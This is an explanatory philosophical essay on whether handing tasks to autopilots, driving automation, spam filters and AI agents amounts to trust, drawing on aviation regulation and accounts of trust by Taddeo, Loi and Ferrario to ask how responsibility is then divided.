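# Whether handing tasks to autopilots and other automated systems is a form of trust, and who is then responsible

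## The argument from delegation to trust

Shortly after an airliner takes off, its crew engages the autopilot, a system that holds the aircraft to a set height and course without anyone steering by hand. Tim Burns, chief technology officer of Merlin, a company that develops autonomous pilot systems, writes in *Merlin CTO* (2026) that the autopilot manages much of the cruise on many commercial flights.

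Philosophers disagree about whether the people on that flight trust the autopilot. Some think they do, since their lives depend on it and they do not check what it does. Others hold that people rely on machines and trust only the people who build and run them. The dispute matters in practice because writers in industry now cite autopilots, cash machines and car brakes to argue that people can come to trust artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. It also bears on who is responsible when a task goes wrong and no person was at the controls.

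Delegation means handing a task to another person or to a system so that it acts towards one's own goal. The crew wants to reach the destination on the planned route, and the autopilot's small corrections help it do so. The passengers delegated earlier and more completely, when they bought their tickets and left all of the flying to the airline.

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the supposition that it will do something, whatever one feels or believes about it. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person need only plan on an event happening to rely on it. A nervous flyer who books a restaurant table for the evening of her arrival relies on the flight, even if she expects the plane to crash.

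Supervision, which many papers call monitoring, means checking a delegated task while it runs and being ready to step in. Someone who checks the autopilot's work by reading the flight data a week later is not supervising it, because they can no longer step in. Supervision ranges from constantly watching every instrument to waiting for an alarm.

Moral responsibility means being the proper target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons for what happened. An investigator who asks a captain why she left the autopilot engaged in severe turbulence treats her as morally responsible, even if she has a good answer. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, so an airline may owe money to an injured passenger even if nobody who worked for it did anything wrong.

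Trust has no neutral definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

### The six steps

The argument that people already trust machines, and can therefore trust AI on the same terms, runs as follows.

1. People hand important tasks to automated systems.
2. They do not supervise each step.
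3. Handing over an important task without supervising it is trust.
4. So people already trust machines.
5. So trusting more capable AI differs only in degree.
6. So people can divide responsibility for what the AI does as they divide it for existing delegation.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, defends steps 1 to 4 in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017). Steps 5 and 6 are a reconstruction of what other people often infer from the first four.

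Steps 1 and 2 are claims about what people do. Taddeo's list of delegated tasks includes algorithms that advise on whom to hire and whom to parole, systems that diagnose disease, and robots that care for the elderly, patrol borders and drive or fly people around the globe. She argues that people leave such systems unsupervised because supervising each run of a decision-making algorithm would take so much time and money that the technology would be unfeasible. Similarly, she argues that in a society without trust in doctors, teachers or drivers, everyone would spend a large part of the day controlling what others do and neglect their own jobs. On this view, users who don't supervise a system are not being careless, because not having to supervise it is much of what they gain by delegating.

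However, people do not treat all automated systems alike. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in May 2026 and found that 59% used AI agents, nearly double the share a year earlier. These systems use an AI model and tools to plan and carry out many steps on a user's behalf. Yet 63% rarely or never let the agents run entirely on autopilot, according to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*. Step 2 may therefore hold for some automated systems and fail for others that are just as popular.

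Step 3 is a claim about what trust is, so no survey could settle it. Taddeo supports it with a definition on which delegation without supervision indicates trust. Ordinary speech also gives it some support. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes how a collision made its writer notice for the first time how much every earlier drive had relied on trust in other motorists, but also in brakes, belts, steering cables and the timing of traffic lights.

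If a reader grants step 3, the conclusion that people already trust machines seems to follow from two observations that few would deny, but there is a gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is that people do not supervise *each step*, while step 3 is about handing a task over without supervising it at all. A pilot who looks over the instruments every few minutes fits step 2 but not step 3. To close the gap, either occasional checks must count as no supervision, or the argument must be limited to people who really do stop looking, such as the passengers with their books. Taddeo is aware of the difference. She thinks it unfeasible to supervise every run of an algorithm, but she also warns that a complete lack of supervision may put safety, security and rights at serious risk.

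Step 5 needs a further assumption, that autopilots and AI agents lie on one scale, with agents further along it. Otherwise, the fact that people trust autopilots does not show that trust in an AI agent is more of the same. Some work on machine ethics leans towards this assumption. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, argues that humans can trust artificial agents and that such trust has levels, which reflect how autonomous the agent is, how much risk the human bears, and whether the two interact directly or indirectly. But these three variables do not make one scale, because a system could have a great deal of autonomy over a trivial task or very little over one that could kill people.

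*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) draws a distinction that is harder to reconcile with step 5. The user of a decision-support system can decide how often to follow its advice, judging case by case, but the user of a self-driving car has to choose whether to trust the system as a whole. If that is right, a user whose system stops advising and starts acting faces a different decision, and her earlier decisions may have given her little practice for it.

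Step 6 moves from trust to responsibility. It assumes that the division of responsibility depends on the act of handing over a task, not on what kind of thing receives it. The models for this division come from delegation between humans. In contract law, a delegator transfers a contractual duty to a delegate, who must perform it for the obligee, the party entitled to the performance. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adopts this scheme, with a human as the delegator and an AI agent as the delegate. Whether software can be a delegate is disputed. Taddeo asks for policies that would assign liability among the designers, providers and users of digital technologies.

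The steps in this argument are less tightly linked than the repeated "so" suggests. A court can divide liability for a failed autopilot among the airline, manufacturer and crew without deciding whether anybody trusted it. A philosopher can agree that people trust autopilots but deny that anything follows about AI agents.

### The argument in use

Philosophers were reasoning along these lines well before the current generation of AI. In *The case for e-trust*, Taddeo and Floridi (2010) call trust that develops in digital contexts or involves artificial agents "e-trust". Their examples of such agents are satellite navigation systems, drones and robotic companions, so e-trust can include the case of a driver who simply follows her device's instruction to turn left.

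Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, published the same year, describes this sort of trust as a matter of daily experience and no longer science fiction. Its examples include a refrigerator that orders food online and Chicago's video surveillance network, which matched camera footage against patterns of events such as murders or terrorist attacks without needing a human to watch the screens. According to Taddeo, the city's entire police department trusted the system to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. This example follows steps 1 to 4, since the task was important and no human monitored the system, so delegating to it was a form of trust.

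Lloyd Carr, a philosopher at Rivier University in New Hampshire, writes in *Trust* that people increasingly find themselves trusting technologies such as the automatic pilot that lands a plane in fog, the cash machine and the surgical robot.

Carr reaches step 4, the conclusion that people trust machines, without relying on step 3. He defines trusting as deciding to expect an agent to do something, in the belief that the agent is trustworthy enough in that respect. The definition does not depend on whether the person also monitors the agent, so a reader who finds step 3 implausible can still reach step 4 through it. But Carr requires a conscious decision, and a passenger who has never thought about the autopilot has not made one. By that standard, much of what the *New Statesman* essay describes would not count as trust either.

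The clearest example of step 5 comes from IBM. In 2016 Guruduth Banavar, then the company's chief science officer for cognitive computing, wrote in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* that people would learn to trust AI through repeated experience, just as they learn that a cash machine will register a deposit or that a car will stop when the driver brakes. The paper summarizes this as "We trust things that behave as we expect them to." It shows that people use the argument, but IBM sells such systems, so the paper is no evidence that the argument is sound. Banavar doesn't rely on familiarity alone, and also asks for testing before release, systems that can explain their recommendations, and compliance with existing law.

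Burns similarly presents autonomy in the cockpit as the continuation of a decades-old trend. A few lines later he calls the result "a new kind of crew member". The two descriptions are in tension because colleagues give a crew member orders and expect that person to account for their actions, and they can't do either with a trend in equipment.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation in a way that comes close to step 6. On its definition, delegating means allocating a task, transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with it, and having means of establishing trust between the parties. This excludes simple outsourcing that a software subroutine could handle. At the far end of the range are fully autonomous agents, which people would have to trust with moral decisions, and the paper describes present agents as severely lacking in the capacity to make them.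 So even a framework that transfers responsibility along with the task recognises a point at which the task becomes different in kind.

### Why the word matters

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* treats the vocabulary as a problem in its own right, to be addressed by conceptual engineering, the philosophical study of which concepts people ought to use. The crew will engage the autopilot whatever philosophers call it, but the choice of word may have effects in at least three places.

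Describing delegation as trust may affect how much people check automated systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past a certain threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. If that carries over to machines, then "trust the system" is advice to check less often. Researchers who study the use of AI tend to be alarmed by such advice. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* classes complete trust without any check on the results as over-reliance, and lists wrongful convictions and medical misdiagnoses as possible consequences of misplaced trust. These researchers regard the absence of checking, which step 3 takes as the mark of trust, as a fault in the user.

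The same difficulty affects measurement. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes trust from delegation because trust is a subjective judgement, while delegation is visible in how users allocate control. On that view, a record of what a user delegated would not show whether she trusted the system. If step 3 is correct, a record that also showed she never checked on it would come close to showing that she trusted it. eWeek reports on a March survey that asked readers of a technology newsletter about letting the AI model Claude run tasks on their computers. Of those asked, 65.4% said they would not trust Claude to do this, and another 31.5% would allow it only under close watch. According to step 3, the second group would be delegating without trust. If trust is instead a matter of belief, some of them might trust Claude a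 good deal and watch it anyway.

Calling reliance on an autopilot "trust" may also affect what people feel entitled to complain about. Many philosophers hold that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. The owner of a broken alarm clock, for example, may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. A passenger who says after a rough landing that the autopilot let her down may be expressing the same kind of disappointment, or she may be saying that she was wronged, in which case she needs someone to hold responsible.

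Carr accepts that people trust self-driving cars and surgical robots, but he says that such machines cannot have obligations or duties. People who trust these machines are therefore trusting something that owes them nothing. If responsibility is transferred with the task, as the definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* allows, a user may suppose that she has also handed over some of the blame. But *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes the consequences of an AI system's conduct as usually falling on the people and organisations around it. A captain who tells an investigator that she trusted the autopilot may mean it as an excuse, but the investigator may record it as an admission that she had stopped checking.

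## What pilots, passengers and computer users hand over

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are the factual claims that people hand important tasks to automated systems and that they do not supervise each step of those tasks. Airliners are a good test case because regulators and manufacturers have documented in detail what the machines do and what the crew must still do.

### What the machines fly

The autopilot moves the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. A handbook from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lists jobs it may do, such as holding a height, climbing or descending to a new one, turning to a heading, following a programmed route and flying an approach to a runway. The autothrottle, also called autothrust, sets engine power to hold a chosen speed or thrust. The flight management system is a planning and navigation computer. The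 crew enters the route and details such as the aircraft's weight, and the computer works out a path and speeds.

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, separates this planning from the "flight guidance system", which carries out the commands and includes the autopilot and autothrottle. It describes the system's main purpose as helping the crew with basic control. The flight director, a third part of the system, only displays steering cues, which pilots follow by hand or, according to the Federal Register (1997), use to monitor the autopilot.

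Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend from 35,000 to 24,000 feet. One pilot dials 24,000 into a panel, selects a descent mode and checks on a display that it has engaged. The autopilot lowers the nose and the autothrottle reduces power. If the pilot dials 14,000 by mistake, the same systems will take the aircraft down to 14,000 just as smoothly. The crew has handed over the steering, but it still has to choose the altitude and notice when the choice is wrong.

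Airline crews leave the steering to the autopilot for nearly all of a flight. In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, Barry (2018) analysed a year of recorder data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 mostly short flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On 95% of them, the pilots flew by hand for less than 7 minutes and 20 seconds, or about a tenth of an average flight. On nearly 80%, they flew by hand for just four minutes. Rice and Winter (2019) give an average of three to six minutes of hand flying for larger aircraft.

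The FAA estimates that crews use automation for 90% of the time in flight, according to the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. This is weaker evidence because the number came from senior FAA officials, according to a footnote in a later Inspector General document, so it is an informed estimate and not a measurement. It also covers more than Barry's figures do, since a pilot can steer by hand while the autothrottle controls the engines. Still, both sources support step 1 for airline flying.

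### What the crew must watch

Regulators let crews use these systems on the condition that someone monitors them. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement first proposed in 1999, explains that the agency has traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce workload but do not relieve the crew of any responsibility for the flight path. The statement also cites guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times.

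Airline crews divide the work between a "pilot flying" and a "pilot monitoring". The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying", but in 2003 the FAA began to stress the newer name because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do. The FAA's *Pilot monitoring* (2024) legally requires every airline pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

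The FAA circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which gives airlines non-binding advice on those manuals, is more detailed. It tells pilots to fly the aircraft mentally while the autopilot is on, and to read the instruments as they would when flying by hand. After each change on the autopilot's panel, they should check the display of active modes. They should also check whether the computer's inputs and outputs look reasonable, because automated systems are usually but not always correct. In one sample the circular cites, pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using the systems.

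In one of its examples, a pilot changes an entry in the flight management system and expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft begins to roll left, the power increases and the nose rises. The pilot immediately disengages the autopilot and autothrottle and flies the aircraft back to where it should be. In another example, the pilot sees the speed falling just as a warning of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) sounds and the guidance switches to escape commands. This pilot decides not to interfere, but is still supervising the automation, as the first pilot was.

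The same circular treats handing control to a colleague very differently from engaging the autopilot. To hand over to a colleague, a pilot says "You have the flight controls", the colleague confirms having them, and the first pilot repeats the words and looks to make sure. The colleague is then the pilot flying. A pilot who engages the autopilot delegates the steering but remains the pilot flying, a role that can pass only to another pilot. The FAA considers that pilot to be controlling the aircraft whether the automation is on or off. It warns airlines that policies concerned only with the use of automation can wrongly shift responsibility from the pilots to the system.

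These documents describe what crews should do, but accidents have shown that crews sometimes stop watching. Training in this duty has also been inadequate. PBS reported that the Inspector General's investigators reviewed 19 airline plans for simulator training and found that only five specifically mentioned pilot monitoring.

Whether step 2 is true of pilots also depends on what counts as a step. An autopilot constantly makes small corrections, and no pilot checks each one. If every correction is a step, step 2 is true of pilots, but it is equally true of drivers whose cars have power steering, and few people would base a theory of trust on power steering. The FAA expects the crew to check every change of height, heading, speed or mode. If these changes are the steps, step 2 is true only of pilots who neglect their duties, such as one who looks over the instruments just every few minutes.

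### How an automatic landing works

The claim that pilots keep control is hardest to defend during an automatic landing, because the autopilot is flying close to the ground and sometimes in fog. Most automatic landings use the instrument landing system, a set of radio transmitters beside the runway. One beam marks the runway's centreline and another marks the angle of descent. The autopilot follows both beams down, then raises the nose and lines the aircraft up with the runway in the last few feet, while the autothrottle reduces the power.

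According to John Cox, a retired airline captain quoted in Fortune (2017), many modern aircraft can touch down, follow the centreline, brake and raise the panels on the wings that reduce lift, but they cannot apply reverse thrust or turn off the runway by themselves. Some can do less. *Autoland*, an article for aviation professionals, notes that on one version of the Boeing 737 the pilot has to steer after touchdown because the autopilot is not connected to the rudder.

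*Automatic Landings in Daily Operation* (Norden, 2011) describes the conditions under which Airbus crews may let the autopilot land. The wind and the slope of the runway must be within limits, no fault may have reduced the aircraft's landing capability, and the airline must have approved the runway and trained the crew. When the airport's low-visibility procedures are not in force, nobody guarantees the quality of the radio signal, so the crew must be especially ready to disconnect the autopilot.

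Norden reports that one European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years, of which 99.3% were successful, and that none of the five unsuccessful landings had significant consequences. This is a manufacturer's account of a single airline, and trained pilots were watching the landings, so it doesn't show how the system would perform alone.

Two of Norden's cases show why the crew matters. On an approach to Singapore, the centreline signal became unreliable and a red warning light came on when the aircraft was about 200 feet above the ground. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. In New York, a crew was practising an automatic landing in a crosswind close to the limit. The aircraft touched down while drifting off the centreline, veered left and hit two runway lights. Norden advises pilots to take over completely as soon as things start to go wrong, and not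 to "assist" the autopilot with the rudder.

In the worst visibility, how much the crew can hand over to an automatic landing system depends on what happens if part of it fails. In slides on low-visibility operations, Airbus (2019) distinguishes "fail-passive" systems, for which the crew is the back-up, from "fail-operational" ones, which have a duplicate system. At the lowest decision heights, a fail-passive system needs a visual range of 125 metres along the runway, while a fail-operational one needs 75. Uruguay's civil aviation authority, DINACIA, defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the landing if any single component fails after the aircraft passes a set point, such as a specified height.

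Even so, two trained pilots supervise an automatic landing. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED*, which reproduces the FAA's manual for pilots, tells crews to watch for unsuitable performance and be ready to disengage the system. Automatic landings also seem to be rare. The European Commission repeats an estimate that about 1% of commercial flights use them, though the figure is too rough to rely on heavily. Airbus (2026) is researching camera-based landing for airports without the ground equipment, but says it is far from certification. Carr's example of an automatic pilot landing a plane in fog is therefore real but unusual.

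### Three delegators on one aircraft

A pilot who uses the autopilot to hold altitude is delegating in the plainest sense, because she could do the task by hand. She can take it back at once, because the FAA's *Flight guidance system* rule requires a quick-disengage control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel and another for the autothrottle on the thrust levers.

However, airline policy may limit her choice. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, many airlines prohibit or discourage manual flying on flights with paying passengers. A pilot under such a policy engages the autopilot partly because her employer wants her to. Another pilot told the Flight Safety Foundation that the change "has forced us to become system monitors more than pilots".

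The airline made many of these choices before the crew arrived. It bought the aircraft, wrote the procedures and decided which runways its crews may use for automatic landings. Some of this requires permission. Under the FAA's *AC 120-118* (2018), airlines may operate in the lowest visibility only as their FAA specifications allow. The airline delegates the flying to its pilots and sets the terms on which they may delegate it to automation. Its dispatchers share operational control of a flight from the ground but cannot disengage the autopilot, and its analysts see the recorder data only after the aircraft has landed.

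The passenger also delegates, but to the airline, which she pays to take her to another city. It is doubtful that she delegates anything to the autopilot, because she never had the task of steering and did not choose the equipment. According to Fortune, most passengers also don't realise how much of the flying is automated. Similarly, someone who hires a builder delegates the building of a house, but it would be odd to say that she delegates the lifting to the builder's crane.

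The passenger's safety does depend on the autopilot, and she does nothing to check it, as a defender of the argument could point out. But this shows only that she is exposed to the autopilot's failures, as is a person on the ground beneath the flight path. If she knows about the autopilot and boards anyway, she relies on it, but a person can rely on a machine without delegating a task to it.

A passenger can delegate to the machine in one situation. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* describes an emergency function for small aircraft that someone on board activates with a guarded button. The system then contacts air traffic control, flies to a suitable runway, lands, stops and shuts the aircraft down. If the pilot has collapsed, a passenger who presses the button has chosen to hand over the flying and has no useful way of checking how well the system does it. Steps 1 and 2 both apply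 to her. But she also has no better option, so she is a poor model for someone deciding whether to let software do their job.

### When a driver may look away

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels distinguish features that the driver must watch from those the driver need not watch. Each level applies to a feature while it is in use, so the same car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

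| Level | What the feature does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a request |
| 3 | Does all of the driving under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
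| 4 | Does all of the driving under set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself if necessary | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Does all of the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

Under the standard, the driver may stop watching the road when a Level 3 feature is in control, and not before. At Level 2 the car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, and the driver must still look ahead for all of it, even if the manufacturer allows hands off the wheel. At Level 3 she may read, but she can't go to sleep, because she has to respond if the car asks her to take over. Waiting for an alarm is the thinnest form of supervision. It disappears at Level 4, as in a taxi with nobody at the wheel. (Whether a driver may legally look away on a given road is a matter for national law.)

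Step 2 is therefore false of a driver who uses a Level 2 feature properly, but true from Level 3 upwards. Step 3 concerns tasks that people hand over without any supervision, so it fits only Levels 4 and 5.

An airline pilot's duties are most like those of a Level 2 driver, even though the autopilot flies most of the route. A fail-operational landing system can finish its task after a fault, much as a Level 4 car can, but the crew must still monitor it. How closely people must supervise a system therefore depends on more than what it can do. Regulators also consider how bad a failure would be and whether a trained person is there to catch it.

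The FAA is wary of such levels for aircraft. *Flightpath Management* points out that crews switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system in many combinations, which cannot be ranked in a simple order except at the two extremes, with everything on or everything off. Step 5 needs a scale running from autopilots to AI agents, which will be even harder to build than one for a single cockpit.

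### Mail, routes, updates and agents

Computer users hand over smaller tasks, and many never decided to. A spam filter usually comes with the mailbox, and the provider chooses it, switches it on and adjusts it without asking. Users can supervise the filter by checking the junk folder and rescuing messages in time, but they can't rescue mail that the provider rejected before delivery. Step 2 is true of the filter for most people on most days, though losing a newsletter matters much less than losing a job offer.

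Satellite navigation divides the task differently. The driver asks for a route and then drives it herself. She sees every turn before she makes it and can ignore any of them. But she hardly supervises the planning, because without the traffic data she can't easily check whether the route is the best one.

Automatic updates are closer to delegation without supervision. The owner of a phone leaves the setting on, and the manufacturer replaces parts of the software overnight. Few owners could judge the new code even if they read it. They can often postpone an update, but undoing one may be difficult or impossible. A company's IT department has more control because it can test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest.

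AI agents vary more than any of these, because the user often decides how much to supervise. A programmer can have a coding agent ask permission before each command, or let it work for an hour and read the result. She can usually restore the earlier version of the code, but she can't take back a message the agent has already sent. Someone who lets an agent book her travel can require it to get her approval before buying. If she doesn't, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, it will be too late to get the money back when she reads the confirmation email.

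The Stack Overflow survey suggests that people who work with software are keen to delegate to agents but reluctant to stop watching them. Although the respondents included developers, who are better placed than most people to check an agent's work, a sizeable minority of respondents let agents run alone more than rarely. So for agents, step 1 is true of many people, while step 2 depends on the user and the task.

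The table sets these delegators side by side. It describes what is usual or what the rules require, and individuals will differ.

| Who delegates, and what | Did they choose to? | Do they supervise? | Can they take the task back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: steering, to the autopilot | Yes, within the airline's policy | Yes, as a duty | Yes, at once |
| Airline: flying, to crew and equipment | Yes, within the regulator's limits | Partly, through dispatchers | Not the steering during a flight |
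| Passenger: the journey, to the airline | Yes, but not the use of an autopilot | No | No |
| Passenger in an emergency: landing, to the aircraft | Yes, with no better option | Not usefully | Not if nobody on board can fly |
| Driver at Level 2: steering and speed | Yes | Yes, throughout | Yes, at once |
| Driver at Level 3: all driving under set conditions | Yes | Only by waiting for a request | Yes |
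| Rider at Level 4: the whole trip | Yes | No | Usually only by ending the trip |
| Mail user: sorting, to a spam filter | Often not | Seldom | Partly, through the junk folder |
| Driver with navigation: choice of route | Yes | Each turn, but not the planning | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Phone owner: maintenance, to the manufacturer | Often by leaving a setting on | No | Sometimes |
| Programmer: coding, to an AI agent | Usually | Usually, to varying degrees | Mostly, by restoring old code |
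| Traveller: booking, to an AI agent | Yes | Only if she approves the purchase | Often not after payment |

Step 1 holds in almost every row, if delegating to a company counts as well as delegating to its machines. Step 2 is false of pilots on duty and drivers at Level 2, but true of passengers and users of much everyday software. The argument needs both steps to be true of the same person, and such a person is hard to find in its usual example, the autopilot. The pilot hands her task to the machine but has to watch it, while the passenger doesn't watch it but handed her journey to an airline. Phone updates and spam filters fit the two steps better, though many of their users never decided to hand anything over.

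## Trust as delegation without supervision

A person who lets their phone update its software automatically overnight has delegated a task without supervising it, which is enough for trust according to step 3.

Everyday judgements lend this some support. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter and then telephone every ten minutes don't trust her much. The philosopher Annette Baier, better known for treating trust as reliance on another person's goodwill, also remarked that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits" (quoted in Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, *How much do you trust me?*, 2023). Economising on supervision can mean doing less of it rather than none, so Baier's wording leaves room for some checks. A pilot who looks over the instruments every few minutes could then trust the autopilot to a degree, which would help to close the gap between steps 2 and 3.

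### Taddeo's definition

Taddeo treats trust as a property of a relation that two parties already have, such as buying, communicating or delegating, whereas most philosophers treat trust itself as a relation between the two parties. She writes buyer A's purchase of goods g from seller B as P(A, B, g), and trust as T(P(A, B, g)). The purchase happens with or without trust, but a buyer who trusts the seller doesn't spend time investigating him first.

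Her argument for this is that if trust held directly between A and B, anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronaut. But a three-place relation, in which A trusts B *to deliver the goods*, avoids this absurd result just as well, and *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) describes that analysis as the more common one.

In Taddeo's definition, a trustor has a goal, and a trustee can perform a task that would achieve it. The trustor chooses to reach her goal through the trustee's work and considers the trustee trustworthy. Their relation is then advantageous to her because she neither does the task nor supervises it, and Taddeo calls this property of the relation trust. In an example from Taddeo's later paper, a man hears from a friend that the grocery shop is closed, and he neither walks there to look nor asks how she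 knows.

Step 3 leaves out one of these conditions, that the trustor considers the trustee trustworthy. In 2017 Taddeo wrote that delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust, which sounds like step 3. But in 2010 she had described delegation and the absence of supervision as *effects* of trust, and an effect can have other causes. For example, a night guard also stops supervising when he falls asleep. So knowing that nobody is watching a system isn't enough to tell whether anybody trusts it.

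Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study trust among people and among software agents, distinguish trusting from delegating. On their layered account, trust in its basic sense is an attitude that consists of someone's expectations and evaluation of another agent. She may then delegate to that agent. A woman can trust a surgeon she never needs, and if the hospital tells her to, a junior doctor can hand a task to software she distrusts. Castelfranchi and Falcone also place monitoring after the decision to trust, when someone checks whether the action succeeded and corrects it if necessary. On this view, a person who supervises can still trust, and step 3 confuses trust with something that often accompanies it.

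Loi and colleagues adopt this definition of monitoring but tie it more closely to trust. They define trust as an estimate of how likely the trustee is to succeed, combined with an intention to keep monitoring low. Because an intention isn't a belief, two people with the same opinion of a system can trust it to different degrees.

Taddeo explains when an agent counts as trustworthy, at least for the software agents with which her model begins. One agent divides another's successes at a given kind of task by its attempts and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold is high enough that delegating the task is likely to be better for the first agent than doing it itself. An agent without a record is not trusted, so strangers deal with each other without trust at first, as Crusoe and Friday do. Taddeo calls trustworthiness a guarantee that the trustee will perform without supervision.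 Ferrario and colleagues find this implausible, because people who trust usually have no guarantee, only enough confidence to make relying on the trustee worthwhile.

Taddeo also treats trust as a matter of degree, using the equation y = (1 − 2x)³, where y is the level of trust and x is the share of the trustor's time and energy that she spends on the task or on supervising it. If she spends none, y is 1, which is full trust. If she spends a tenth, y is about 0.5. If she spends half, y is 0, and if she spends all of it, y is −1, which is complete distrust. The exponent of three is a modelling choice, and Taddeo allows other odd exponents to represent safer or more dangerous settings.

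Taddeo warns against a complete lack of supervision, a habit she calls "trust and forget". A technology can blend into its surroundings so well that people remember it only when something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had misclassified 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Taddeo suggests on-screen messages that remind users when an algorithm has chosen their search results, but she thinks such fixes are piecemeal and prefers laws that require transparency and human oversight.

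This seems to conflict with her own definition, on which more oversight means less trust. Loi and colleagues offer a solution. In their theory, monitoring lowers people's trust only if they do it themselves and bear the burden. If a regulator audits the software, its users can trust it fully without monitoring it themselves.

### A formula for how much someone trusts

Loi and colleagues use "reliance" more narrowly than most philosophers do. They define it as a limited interaction in which X depends on Y to reach a shared goal. This excludes the case of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, because Kant did not intend to tell them the time. Whether an autopilot shares its crew's goal is debatable, but the theory is meant to cover artificial agents.

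Trust, in this theory, obeys two rules. The more X monitors Y, the less X trusts Y, if X's view of Y's reliability stays the same. And for a given amount of monitoring, X trusts Y more when X expects to gain more from relying on Y. The expected gain, which they call the stakes, is:

S(m) = p(m) × G − (1 − p(m)) × L

In this equation, m is the money X plans to spend on monitoring before the task starts, and p(m) is X's own estimate of the chance of success with that much monitoring. G is what X gains if the task succeeds, and L is what X loses if it fails. The level of trust, t, in a slightly rearranged form, is:

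t = [1 + (q − 1) × I(m)]^(−1/(q − 1)), where I(m) = ∫₀ᵐ du / S(u)

The integral I(m) adds up 1/S(u) over all monitoring u from zero to m. Each extra dollar of monitoring therefore lowers trust more when the stakes are small than when they are large. Trust falls more slowly as monitoring grows if q, which must be greater than 1, is higher. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to t = 1/(1 + I(m)). Trust is 1 when there is no monitoring and approaches zero as monitoring grows without limit.

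In their worked example, a chief executive named Claire gives her employees a project that would gain the company $150,000 or lose it $100,000. She puts the chance of success without monitoring at 60%, which makes the stakes $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring, which she thinks will raise the chance to 86% and the stakes to $115,000. If her confidence grows evenly with spending, the integral is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83. With q at 2, her level of trust is 1/1.83, or about 0.55.

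Claire is therefore 86% confident in her employees but trusts them only about halfway, because part of her confidence comes from watching them. It seems right to distinguish the two, since a prison governor may be almost certain that the inmates will be in their cells tonight, but nobody would call that trust.

Loi and colleagues don't mention that Claire's $65,000 of monitoring raises the stakes by exactly $65,000. On her own figures, then, she neither gains nor loses by monitoring. Another manager with the same figures could just as sensibly leave the team unmonitored, and the formula would give him a trust level of 1. The two managers would differ in how inclined they were to check, although their calculations were identical. This is good evidence that the formula measures something other than the result of a calculation.

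### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, develops these ideas into a general account of trust in AI. He begins with what people want when they rely on an AI system. They want to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which he calls appropriate reliance. They also want to do this without wasting time or effort, and to base their reliance on what the system can actually do.

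His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob relies on the system appropriately, but doing so takes him a long time. He checks the official documentation against the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has an engineer build him a special interface so he can study how the model works. His colleagues do as well with far less effort. When they tease him, he replies that you can never be too sure.

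Ferrario concludes that the colleagues trust the system more than Bob does, and that trust is a measure of how efficient reliance is. On this view, every case of reliance involves some degree of trust.

If Ferrario is right, people obviously trust machines, because they rely on them. Step 4 would then follow without steps 2 and 3. But it would also be much less interesting, since a pilot who watches the autopilot with her hand on the disconnect button would also trust it, though not very much. To reach a conclusion about AI agents, one would have to show how much people trust autopilots and whether that much trust is wise.

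The claim that all reliance involves trust also goes further than the model it builds on. Loi and colleagues assign a level of trust only where the trustor expects to gain overall. The nervous flyer with the restaurant booking doesn't expect to, because she relies on a plane that she expects to crash. She has no level of trust under their theory but some under Ferrario's principle, and it is hard to see what that trust would consist in.

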